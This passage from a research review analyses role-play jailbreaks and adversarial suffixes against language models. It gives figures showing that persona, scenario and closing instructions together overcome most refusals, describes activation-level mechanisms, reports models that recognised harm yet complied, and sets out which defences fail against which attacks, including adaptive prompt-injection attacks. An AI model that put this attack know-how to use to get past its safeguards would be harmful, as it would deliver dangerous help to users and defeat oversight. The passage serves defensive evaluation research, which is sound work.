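The later run is the better test of role-play, because it kept the system message the same throughout. Chowdhury and colleagues included or left out the persona, scenario and closing instructions in all eight combinations, using 257 AdvBench and 200 HarmBench requests. The judge separated refusals from harmful compliance, meaning concrete help towards a harmful goal, and from everything else, such as safe discussion or an answer that wandered off topic. These are the averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5:

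| Added to the request | Harmful compliance | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

The scenario, persona and closing instructions each have little effect alone. Adding the scenario to a plain request raises harmful compliance by 5.4 percentage points, but adding it to a prompt that already has closing instructions raises it by 39.4. The closing instructions add 12.5 points to a plain request and 46.5 to one with a scenario. The persona adds 3.7 points to a plain request, 31.2 to one with a scenario, and 14.4 to one with both a scenario and closing instructions. An evaluator who tested each part only on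 its own would never see harmful compliance above 26.4% and could easily conclude that role-play was a minor problem.

The parts can also substitute for each other. With Qwen3 included and no persona, the scenario and closing instructions together raised harmful compliance by 35.0 points more than the sum of their separate effects. With a persona, they raised it by 9.2 points less than that sum, presumably because the persona combined with either one already produces much of the increase.

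This finer pattern is less certain than the large effects. The judge marked 9,302 of 58,496 responses as uncertain. Chowdhury and colleagues recalculated the results as if all the uncertain and "other" labels were wrong in the least favourable way. The scenario would still increase harmful compliance when closing instructions were present, and closing instructions would still increase it when the scenario was present, but the 35.0-point and 9.2-point differences could change sign.

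Refusal rates alone also don't show how harmful compliance differs between combinations. Models refused about 24% of requests with either a persona and scenario or a scenario and closing instructions, but harmful compliance was 50.5% with the first combination and 65.8% with the second. The remaining answers, neither refusals nor harmful, were more common with a persona and scenario. Closing instructions specify what the answer should contain, which may turn some vague answers into usable ones.

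### Where the harm signal fades

To see what role-play changes inside the models, Chowdhury and colleagues paired each harmful request with a benign one that had the same topic, grammatical form and type of output but no harmful goal. In an invented example, a request for a letter that tricks pensioners out of their savings could be paired with a request for a letter that warns them about such tricks. Subtracting the average activations for the benign requests from those for the harmful ones gives a difference that should mostly reflect harm.

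They measured the contrast for plain requests, then again with both versions inside a wrapper, and compared the two:

score = (wrapped contrast · plain contrast) / ‖plain contrast‖²

A score of 1 means that the contrast is as strong inside the wrapper as without it, in the original direction. A score of 0 means that nothing is left in that direction. They calculated one score over the tokens of the request and another over the assistant-start tokens, and compared requests where role-play removed the refusal with requests where the model still refused. The ranges below cover Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers:

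| Where and when | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| At the request, refusal lost | 0.75–0.80 | 0.79–0.85 |
| At the assistant-start tokens, refusal lost | 0.09–0.14 | 0.17–0.25 |
| At the assistant-start tokens, refusal kept | 0.26–0.30 | 0.35–0.40 |

Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern "safety-relay attenuation". Most of the contrast remains at the request, but little remains at the assistant-start tokens, especially when the attack works. Qwen3 showed the same drop, from 0.76 to 0.07 on AdvBench, but role-play always overcame its refusals, so successful attacks can't be compared with failed ones.

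The score at the request is high partly because these models process text from left to right, so closing instructions that come after the request can't change the activations there. Comparing requests the model stopped refusing with those it still refused is more informative, because both scores come from the same tokens. In some settings the model still refused only a handful of requests, but the gap in scores remained when Chowdhury and colleagues excluded the smallest groups, and when they used the same plain contrast for both groups.

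The contrast mainly weakens. On AdvBench, it shrank to 17–29% of its plain size at the assistant-start tokens, compared with 88–99% at the request. At the assistant-start tokens, it also turned away from its original direction. Twenty combinations of model, benchmark and wrapper had both lost and kept refusals. In all 20, the contrast shrank more when the refusal was lost, but it turned further in only 13.

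Adversarial suffixes also act at the assistant-start tokens, by dominating attention there. Role-play may weaken the signal differently, since the hand-written order to comply that Ben-Tov and colleagues tested dominated attention less than GCG suffixes did. Chowdhury and colleagues didn't measure dominance, so this comparison is a guess.

### Restoring the signal

If the model complies partly because the contrast has faded, restoring the contrast should restore refusal. Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing part of the contrast to the activations at the assistant-start tokens, without changing the prompt. At the best settings, Llama again refused every request it had stopped refusing, in all four wrappers and on both benchmarks. Qwen2.5 refused between 71% and 100% of them, depending on the wrapper. In Qwen3, the edit raised refusal by 100 percentage points in one wrapper and by only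 0.2 in another.

The opposite edit, removing the contrast from plain requests without role-play, stopped up to 96.8% of refusals. Both sets of results show that these activations can control refusal. But they are the best results from a search over many layers and strengths, tested on the same requests used to derive the contrast, so the edits would probably work less well on new requests.

Chowdhury and colleagues also tested 258 AdvBench requests that had not been used to calculate the edits, although at least 230 of them had appeared in earlier analyses of Llama. They moved the activations towards their average value in prompts that lacked one part of the wrapper. In prompts with no persona, undoing the scenario lowered harmful compliance by 13.2 to 71.7 points across the four models, and undoing the closing instructions lowered it by 10.9 to 35.0 points.

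The same edits also made the models refuse more benign requests. Undoing the scenario raised refusal of the benign counterparts by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. Like Claude v1.3, the edited models refused more harmful role-play partly because they refused more role-play in general. Such a defence would score very well on a test that contained only attacks.

More precise edits may reduce this side effect. In Llama, Chowdhury and colleagues found three attention heads in one layer that carried much of the scenario's effect. They replaced these heads' outputs at the assistant-start tokens with their outputs on the same prompt without the scenario. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points, while refusal of benign requests rose by only 0.4 points. Replacing the outputs of random groups of other heads had no such effect.

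This still isn't a usable defence, because a real system wouldn't have a copy of the attacker's prompt with the scenario removed. Even before the edit, only 14.3% of the benign answers were useful and 57.4% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, so the small change after it can't show that the edit preserves good answers. Copying the heads' output in the other direction, from a prompt with the scenario into one without it, raised harmful compliance by only 20.5 points, so the heads alone don't determine whether the model complies.

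It is also unclear what the three heads respond to. Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that they distinguish acting out a scenario from analysing it. But the heads may respond to the wording, because copying the heads' outputs between differently worded prompts that both asked for analysis also changed the results.

### Recognising harm and complying anyway

The contrast that survives at the request fits with other evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues examined plain harmful requests that models had mistakenly answered. Activations at the last token of the instruction resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the last token of the whole prompt they resembled those for harmless requests that the model had accepted.

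Because the harmfulness signal survives some jailbreaks, a defence could read it directly. Latent Guard, a defence of this kind by Zhao and colleagues, detected 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks on the model Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. Like role-play, persuasion uses ordinary language and leaves no odd text for a filter to find, though the two aren't quite the same.

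Harmfulness readings from a single token can be misleading. Chang and colleagues measured a similar harm direction at the last token of the instruction in their small models, and in 71 of 75 pretraining runs the readings depended on which token that was. If harmful and harmless requests tend to end differently, a difference in punctuation can look like a difference in harm. This problem is less likely to affect the results of Chowdhury and colleagues, because they averaged over the whole request and matched each harmful request with a benign one of similar form, although nobody independently checked the benign requests.

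*HARC* (2026) gives a similar account of DAN. The prompt lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. Once the model had begun a harmful answer, both signals became strong, but too late to stop the answer. This fits the finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens. Prompts from PAIR, the attack in which a second model rewrites the request, instead lowered the harmfulness signal while the refusal signal was active. Jailbreaks in readable language therefore don't all work the same way, and a defence based on the harmfulness signal might catch DAN but miss PAIR.

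*Knowing-but-Doing* (Qin and colleagues, 2026), a study of role-play jailbreaks cited by Chowdhury and colleagues, found that some models gave harmful answers even though their own written reasoning acknowledged the safety risks. Recognising the risk is evidently not enough to make a model refuse if the instructions to stay in the role still determine its answer.

Reasoning before answering didn't help much in the tests by Chowdhury and colleagues either. With role-play prompts from AdvBench, Qwen3's harmful compliance was 97.4% without written reasoning and 91.1% with it. On HarmBench, it was 87.5% without reasoning and 87.9% with it. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the model could write more tokens when reasoning. The contrast at the assistant-start tokens was already weak before the reasoning began.

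With the red-team wrapper, Llama 3.1 70B still refused 64.8% of AdvBench requests, whereas the smaller 8B version refused 8.5%, although the judging methods differed. Even so, harmful compliance in the 70B model rose from 2.5% to 34.2%. Wei and colleagues found a similar difference between models in 2023, when one role-play prompt worked on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 and 75% with GPT-4. But GPT-4 was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 to requests encoded in Base64, because it could read them. Greater capability may help a model resist role-play while exposing it to attacks that a weaker model wouldn't understand.

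## Does resisting one of these attacks mean resisting the other?

Resisting one of these attacks doesn't reliably mean resisting the other. Role-play prompts and adversarial suffixes both weaken refusal just before the model answers, but they do so through different mechanisms, and many defences block only one.

| | Role-play prompt | Adversarial suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Text output only | Gradients or output probabilities, from the target or from a similar open model |
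| Cost | A few minutes of writing, or some calls to a second language model | Up to 256,000 model evaluations for one GCG suffix, then almost nothing to reuse it |
| Readability | Ordinary prose | Usually gibberish |
| Change inside the model | The signal of harm stays strong at the request but fades at the assistant-start tokens | The suffix dominates attention at the assistant-start tokens, and the refusal direction weakens |
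| Defences that work best | Safety training on role-play, and classifiers that judge meaning (with mixed results) | Perplexity filters, random changes to the input, training against GCG |
| Typical users | Anyone with a chat window | Mainly researchers and skilled attackers with an open model |

### The case for one shared safeguard

Both attacks act at the assistant-start tokens. If refusal depends on one signal at that point, a defence that protects the signal should help against both.

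Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested whether one type of jailbreak could be used to undo another. They collected 25 types, including GCG suffixes and persona prompts, and tried them with 352 harmful requests on four open chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each type that worked well, they compared the model's activations at the end of the instruction with and without the jailbreak:

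jailbreak vector = mean [activation (request with jailbreak) − activation (request alone)]

They then subtracted this vector from the activations at every token while the model processed other prompts that had jailbroken it. If the types of jailbreak had nothing in common, a vector made from one type would do little to stop the other types.

The GCG vector stopped every tested jailbreak on all three models for which the researchers could build one. The vector from AIM, a popular prompt that asks the model to play an amoral adviser, left at most 4.3% of the jailbreaks working on any of the four models. A random vector of the same size left 57–71% working, so merely disturbing the model can't explain the effect.

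This is good evidence that the jailbreaks share something that matters for compliance, but they may share only the last step. Each vector comes from prompts that make refusal less likely, so each probably contains a "less refusal" component. Subtracting any of these vectors would then push the model back towards refusing, whatever had weakened the refusal. Ball and colleagues also think the vectors share a component, which they relate to the refusal direction. The vectors were otherwise fairly different, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

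### The case for different routes

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests on five open models, and trained probes (small classifiers that take a model's activations as input) to predict whether each attack would succeed. The probes used only the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything.

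On attack methods in their training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two, where guessing would give 50%. The probes were then trained on nine of the ten most successful attacks and tested on the tenth, with each attack left out in turn. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning, on which the probes recognised unfamiliar attacks more reliably.

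Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks rely on different features of the prompt. If all successful jailbreaks affected a model's activations in the same way, a probe trained on nine of them should recognise the tenth. When they used their probes to steer the models' activations, the models complied more or less often as intended, so the probes had found features that affect behaviour.

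But a probe can also fail on a new attack because it learned to separate successes from failures using cues specific to one attack, such as quirks of wording. A shared trace could exist without the probe learning to use it. The study therefore shows that a detector trained on some attacks may miss others, but it can't rule out a common mechanism.

The two studies are compatible if the attacks produce different activations early in the model but similar ones later. Xu and colleagues found a pattern like this when they plotted activations for successful jailbreaks. In an early layer, prompts from different attack methods formed separate clusters. In a deep layer, the jailbreaks were all in one region, far from the harmless prompts. The plots can't show that being in that region causes the model to comply.

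In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests on 20 open models and sampled ten answers to each prompt. They measured how similar two models were by checking whether both represented the same harmless prompts as close neighbours. A jailbreak's strength on one model generally predicted its success on another better when the models were similar, and no very similar pair had poor transfer.

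Angell and colleagues also made some models more similar by training one to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. Jailbreaks then transferred better between them. They argue that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, which goes deeper than gaps in safety training. That may be true of both role-play and suffix attacks, but the study pools its 33 strategies. It shows that two models can share a weakness, but not whether the same weakness makes one model vulnerable to both attacks.

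### Filters that look for gibberish

The clearest differences come from defences that act on the prompt before the model answers. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how predictable a prompt is:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token, given the tokens before it)

Ordinary prose has low perplexity because each word is fairly likely given the previous ones. A garbled suffix has high perplexity, so a filter can block it by rejecting any prompt above some perplexity threshold.

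Suppose a ten-token request has an average negative log probability of 3 per token, which gives a perplexity of about 20. Adding a 20-token suffix that averages 10 per token raises the perplexity to about 2,100, so a filter with a threshold of 500 would block it. A 300-token role-play prompt that averages 3 per token still has a perplexity of about 20, so it would pass.

An attacker can also combine role-play with a suffix. If the same request and suffix follow a 300-token template, the suffix is only a small part of the prompt, so averaging hides its effect and the overall perplexity is about 31. A windowed filter, which checks a few tokens at a time, could find the suffix, but it is also more likely to block harmless prompts that contain a short stretch of unusual text, such as a product code.

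Random perturbation exploits another weakness of suffixes, their dependence on exact tokens. SmoothLLM, the best-known defence of this kind, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. Changing even a few characters can split a suffix into different tokens and destroy its effect. Perturbation should do much less against role-play, because the innkeeper prompt would still make sense with a typo in every other word.

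Neither defence makes the model better at refusing, so a low success rate for suffix attacks when one of them is in use is no reason to expect a low rate for role-play attacks.

### R2D2, a model trained against GCG

Safety training can be just as narrow. HarmBench introduced R2D2, a model trained to refuse harmful requests with GCG suffixes attached. GCG then worked on only 6% of requests, so R2D2 looked very robust when judged by GCG alone.

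Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, attacked it with prompt templates and suffixes. Their general template gives the model rules for wording its answer, and their in-context template contains an example of harmful compliance for the model to imitate. They found the suffixes by random search, a trial-and-error method that needs only the model's output probabilities.

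| Attack on R2D2 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GCG | 6% |
| PAIR | 48% |
| TAP, a tree-search version of PAIR | 61% |
| General template | 8% |
| General template and searched suffix | 12% |
| In-context template | 90% |
| In-context template and searched suffix | 100% |

The first three figures come from HarmBench's own tests, which used different requests and a different judge. The others come from 50 AdvBench requests.

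The template alone succeeded on all but five requests, and adding the suffix made the attack succeed on those too. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose the in-context template because R2D2 had learned to refuse prompts structured as a request followed by a suffix. The result shows that a model can resist GCG and still fail against readable text, but it doesn't show how R2D2 would respond to a persona, because the template isn't role-play.

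In the same study, Llama 2 7B showed the reverse pattern. The general template never worked on its own. Adding a searched suffix raised success to 50%, and starting each search from a suffix that had worked on an easier request raised it to 100%. The in-context template, which had worked so well on R2D2, was less effective on Llama 2. An evaluator using only the general template would have concluded that Llama 2 was perfectly robust, and one using only GCG would have concluded that R2D2 was nearly so.

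Combined attacks are useful for finding failures but make them harder to explain. If the researchers had reported only the 100% success rate against R2D2, a reader could have concluded that its training against suffixes had failed. Testing the template with and without the suffix shows that suffixes were not the model's main weakness.

### Defence results by attack type

Several defences have now been tested on more than one kind of attack. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, used 100 harmful requests and gave each attack a fixed number of tries. The table shows the percentage of requests for which GPT-3.5 gave a harmful answer at least once:

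| Defence | Bare suffix | Template and suffix | SequentialBreak | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Perplexity filter | 2% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (input) | 71% | 0% | 59% | 96% |
| WildGuard (input) | 3% | 0% | 26% | 72% |
| Safety reminder | 3% | 96% | 98% | 94% |
| Llama Guard 3 (output) | 17% | 4% | 97% | 41% |

The bare suffixes come from DSN, a method similar to GCG, and the template and suffix come from Andriushchenko and colleagues. SequentialBreak hides the request among a series of others, such as a list of questions. ReNeLLM has a second model reword the request and place it inside another task. Prompt Guard, WildGuard and Llama Guard are classifiers, and the safety reminder is text added to the user's prompt.

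The perplexity filter stopped nearly all the bare suffixes but had no effect on the other attacks, including the one with a suffix inside a long template. Prompt Guard blocked every prompt that combined the template and suffix, probably because the template looks like a jailbreak, but the bare suffixes still succeeded on 71% of requests.

The safety reminder also worked very well against bare suffixes on GPT-3.5, but on the open model Vicuna the suffixes still succeeded on 59% of requests. The suffixes were optimised without the reminder, so a new search with it in place could produce quite different results.

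Part of the difference between attacks comes from the number of tries per request, which ranged from 15 for suffixes to 80 for ReNeLLM. But the gap remains with fewer tries. In a single run of each attack, with five suffixes or twenty ReNeLLM prompts per request, WildGuard reduced the success rate from 88% to 2% for suffixes but only from 63% to 37% for ReNeLLM.

Luo and Han have no per-attack results for SmoothLLM or the windowed perplexity filter, because they dropped both earlier for reducing the quality of ordinary answers more than other defences did. They also left fixed persona prompts out of the defence tests. DAN, AIM and the similar Developer Mode prompt worked on at most 1% of requests with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which was less often than plain requests worked. SequentialBreak and ReNeLLM are fluent and use invented settings or tasks, but they are only rough substitutes for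 role-play.

The tests without defences do include both families. With GPT-3.5, GCG suffixes worked on 99% of requests and the AIM persona prompt on 2%. On Llama 2, DSN suffixes reached 97%, while none of the three persona prompts got above 9%. Llama 3.1 8B was more vulnerable to personas: DAN reached 57% and Developer Mode 59%, compared with 40% for GCG and 30% for DSN. The suffixes did worse there even though they had fifteen tries per request and the persona prompts had five. However, the suffixes came from searches on Vicuna and Llama 2, and a search on Llama 3.1 might well have done better.

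Newer models show similar gaps. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4-mini gave harmful answers to 2% of requests with suffixes alone, 52% with ReNeLLM, and 74% with the template and suffix. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the figures were 28.5%, 92%, and 96%. These suffixes also came from older open models.

Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern with Llama Guard on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The filter cut the success of the combined template and suffix attack by 99–100%. It cut PAIR's success by 25% on Mistral and not at all on Llama, and that of persuasion by about a third on both. The filter also stopped 96–98% of successful attacks from GPTFuzzer, which modifies readable jailbreak templates, so readability can't be the whole explanation. Llama Guard may detect familiar templates more easily than new prompts that a second model writes for each request.

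One defence in the same study, Hidden State Guard, did work against most attack types. It classifies prompts from the model's internal activations, and it cut success by at least 96% for eleven of thirteen attacks, including PAIR, persuasion, and the template and suffix. This is what we would expect if different jailbreaks produce similar internal states. The guard did much worse against an attack spread over several messages and one that translates requests into other languages. The results from Kirch and colleagues are another reason to test such a guard on attacks unlike its training examples.

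### The MLCommons results

The MLCommons benchmark, by Maple and colleagues, covers newer open-weight models and a wider range of prompts. It applied twelve attacks and scored eleven of them, leaving one out because the judge couldn't assess it properly. The overall rise in unsafe responses, from 11.08% to 18.65%, hides considerable variation by type of attack:

| Type of attack | Unsafe responses |
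|---|---|
| Role-play and templates | 35.7% |
| Wrappers and schemas | 32.8% |
| Encoding, direct override and perturbation | 12.0–14.9% |

Wrappers and schemas put the request inside a structured format for the answer. Direct override tells the model to ignore its instructions, and perturbation changes the surface of the text. Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks work better when they make the request seem legitimate or give the model a structure to fill in than when they only disguise the wording. This fits Chowdhury and colleagues' finding that a scenario and closing instructions work especially well together.

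The low rate for encoding may reflect weak ability, as it did for GPT-3.5 with Base64, rather than strong refusal. The judge also wrongly flagged many safe responses, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the large gap between the attack types.

Attacks also had more effect on requests that systems usually refuse. They raised the rate of unsafe responses from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime and from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons. For sexual content, which already had a rate of 20.31% without attacks, the rate fell slightly to 17.67%.

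The three smaller systems had an average increase of about 21 percentage points. Three of the five larger ones, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, were safer under attack than with plain requests. MLCommons withholds each system's results by type of attack because the judge's errors are too large to give a proper margin of error. Without those results, it is impossible to say whether the systems that resisted role-play also resisted the other attacks, or whether each had its own weak point.

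The benchmark also can't show whether role-play is stronger than a suffix optimised on the target model, because it includes no suffixes of that kind. Some of its attacks use a search to write prompts, but MLCommons tries to keep the models used for that search out of the test. MLCommons keeps the individual attacks secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they include even a suffix optimised on another model.

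### What an average hides

Suppose an evaluator tests a defence with nine suffix configurations, varying the length and random seed, and one role-play configuration. All the suffixes fail, and the role-play prompt works on 90% of requests. The average success rate is

(9 × 0% + 1 × 90%) / 10 = 9%

The defence looks fairly strong here because of the mix of attacks. With one suffix configuration and nine role-play configurations, and the same 90% success rate for each role-play configuration, the average against the same defence would have been 81%. The first average describes an attacker who picks a configuration at random, but a real attacker who finds that role-play works will keep using it.

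Reporting the results by family gives 0% for suffixes and 90% for role-play in both tests. This is more useful to the developer because it shows what to fix, and it prevents the evaluator from improving the score by adding more suffixes that fail. Union coverage would also reveal the problem, since 90% of requests are broken by at least one configuration, but it wouldn't identify the family responsible.

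Published results have the same problem on a smaller scale. Luo and Han combined Prompt Guard and WildGuard on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and reported an average reduction in attack success of 84.8%. Success rates fell to zero for bare suffixes and for the template with a suffix, but ReNeLLM still worked on 57% of requests. Someone choosing a defence from the average alone could reasonably expect much better protection against ReNeLLM.

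Success rates can vary widely even within one family of attacks. Old persona prompts such as DAN almost never worked on GPT-4o, while the role-play wrappers that Chowdhury and colleagues wrote overcame nearly all refusals in Qwen3 14B. Those are different models, but an evaluator who tested role-play only with DAN would have little basis to say that a system resists role-play attacks.

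## Why do small attack sets overstate robustness?

A small attack set can miss the attack that works best against a defence. Leaving an attack out can only hide failures, so any resulting error makes the defence look stronger than it is.

### The best attack sets the score

Suppose A is the set of all attacks that a real attacker could use against a defence, and T is the smaller set that an evaluator tries. If the judge scores every response correctly, then

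max ASR(a) over attacks a in T ≤ max ASR(a) over attacks a in A

The measured worst case is the success rate of the best attack in the test set T, and the true worst case is the success rate of the best attack in A, the set of all available attacks. Every attack in T is also in A, so the true worst case can't be lower than the measured one. If a test contains three attacks with success rates of 3%, 5% and 8%, the measured worst case is 8%. Adding a fourth attack with a 2% success rate leaves it at 8%, while adding one with a 90% success rate raises it to 90%. Union coverage, the share of requests broken by at least one attack, also can't fall when an attack is added, because the requests already broken still count.

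Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, made this argument about image classifiers. They called the gap a model's "obscurity" to an attack:

obscurity = true worst-case risk − risk measured with that attack

A model has high obscurity when the attack misses many of its mistakes. One defence, which cleaned up images before classifying them, had 75% accuracy under the kind of attack used in its original evaluation but 0% under a stronger one. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes the extreme case, in which the evaluator searches only part of the space open to an attacker and so measures a risk of zero for a classifier whose true risk is one.

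The inequality gives the direction of the error but not its size. A hundred attacks can all miss the same weakness, although one attack is enough if it is the best one. The error tends to be large when the test leaves out a whole attack family, when developers have fitted the defence to the attacks in the test, or when the evaluator runs a suitable attack with too little effort or without adapting it to the defence.

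### The precedent from image classifiers

An adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong label. Attackers usually find such changes by following the classifier's gradient, much as GCG uses gradients to choose tokens. A defence that makes the gradient useless can therefore look robust even though the adversarial examples still exist.

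*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR 2018. Seven depended on gradients being useless to attackers. New attacks that worked around this defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, with no more access than the original papers allowed. The other two defences used adversarial training, and the better one kept 47% accuracy under attack, in line with its paper's claims.

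Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that an attack isn't working properly, such as a weaker attacker doing better than a stronger one. If random guessing finds adversarial examples and a gradient search doesn't, the search has failed, and its low success rate is not evidence of robustness. The same check would have raised doubts about R2D2, the language model trained against GCG, because PAIR did much better against it than GCG did, with far less access to the model.

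Researchers responded by testing defences with adaptive attacks. Almost no papers on image defences did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated all thirteen recent defences they examined. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, but no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

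Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that a fixed set of attacks can be effective without an expert attacking each defence by hand, if the attacks are sufficiently different. Their set, AutoAttack, has only four attacks. Two follow gradients towards different objectives, one looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and one searches at random without gradients. The defence fails on an image if any of the four succeeds.

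Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 models. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. AutoAttack's four attacks often gave different results. One model's accuracy was 79% under one attack, the same as with no attack, and 20% under another.

AutoAttack can still miss a weakness that none of its four attacks exploits. Yao, Bielik and colleagues made this criticism and built a system that assembles an attack from reusable parts to suit each defence. It outperformed AutoAttack in tests on 24 defences. Croce and Hein themselves proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, to which researchers would add attacks designed for each defence.

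### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers forgot these lessons when they turned to language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (released October 2025, published at USENIX Security 2026), they attacked twelve recent defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

The study tested only two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks. It tested the other ten against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as an email, to make the system do something its user didn't ask for. The study therefore provides more evidence about how people test defences in general than about jailbreaks in particular.

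The researchers used four kinds of search. The first was GCG. The second used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, rewarding it for attacks that came closer to succeeding. The third kept a pool of earlier attempts and had a language model rewrite the promising ones. The fourth was a competition in which more than 500 people tried to defeat the defences for $20,000 in prizes. None of these methods was fundamentally new, but unlike in earlier evaluations, the researchers chose a method to suit each defence, let it learn from the defended system's responses, and gave it a much larger budget.

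| Defence | What it does | Success of the automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | 100% |
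| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the input or output | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the input | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 95% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a hidden test task | Above 80% |

The last figure is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task rather than a success rate. Adapting to the defence made attacks on MELON more successful. A search with no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one with a full description of it succeeded 95% of the time.

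Static attacks succeeded far less often. MetaSecAlign had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for AI agents that comes with ready-made injections. The same injections succeeded against Spotlighting as little as 1% of the time.

But the 1% is mostly due to the underlying model in that test, MetaSecAlign, which already resists familiar injections. Even without Spotlighting, the static attack succeeded against it only 5% of the time. Spotlighting did very little for Gemini 2.5 Pro in either test. The static attack succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, while the adaptive search succeeded 99% of the time with it and 100% without it.

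The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence added, but the adaptive search worked 75% of the time. A new defence tested on this model with the static attack would have got a perfect score, even if it did nothing.

GPT-5 Mini is also the main exception to the high success rates in the table. The search succeeded 47% of the time with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard, so these defences may have helped somewhat. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise these rates. The pattern elsewhere makes that plausible, but they didn't test it, and results varied a lot between runs of the search.

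Human attackers found weaknesses that the automated search missed. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries each, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. The comparison favors the people, because many of them tried independently and the search ran only once per scenario. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The combined human success rate of 100% is therefore better evidence for using many different attackers than for people being better attackers than the search. Still, an evaluator relying on one run of the search would have judged about nine of these scenarios safe, even though at least one person broke each of them.

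### Defences fitted to known attacks

Some of the twelve defences did badly because their developers built them using known attacks. RPO's protective prompt was optimised against earlier attacks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign were trained on examples of attacks, and most of the filters are classifiers trained on known jailbreaks and injections. Testing such a defence on similar attacks partly measures how well it fits its training examples. This overfitting is a familiar problem in machine learning, but it does more damage in security.

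A spam filter that overfits to last year's spam will still catch some of this year's, since much of it will be similar, but an attacker who knows that a defence blocks familiar prompts has every reason to write an unfamiliar one. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

Training against attacks can improve robustness. For image classifiers, training on a fixed set of adversarial examples failed quickly, but rerunning the attack on the current model throughout training produced real robustness to that kind of attack. The attack used in training also has to be strong. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, partly because a model trained on weak attacks doesn't learn to resist stronger ones.

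A benchmark can also favour some defences even if no developer trains on it. If fifty teams try ideas on the same list of attacks and publish only those that do well, the published defences will tend to suit that list. Nobody has measured how much this selection affects jailbreak research, but it is a good reason to test defences on attacks their developers haven't seen.

### Attacks that take more than one message

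A test can include many attacks and still leave out a common kind. For several years, most automated jailbreaks consisted of a single message, although people usually talk to chat assistants over several turns. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested defences against multi-turn attacks in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. At Scale AI, experienced red-teamers attacked four defences built on Llama 3 8B, using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Up to three people worked independently on each request, and each person had 30 minutes per request.

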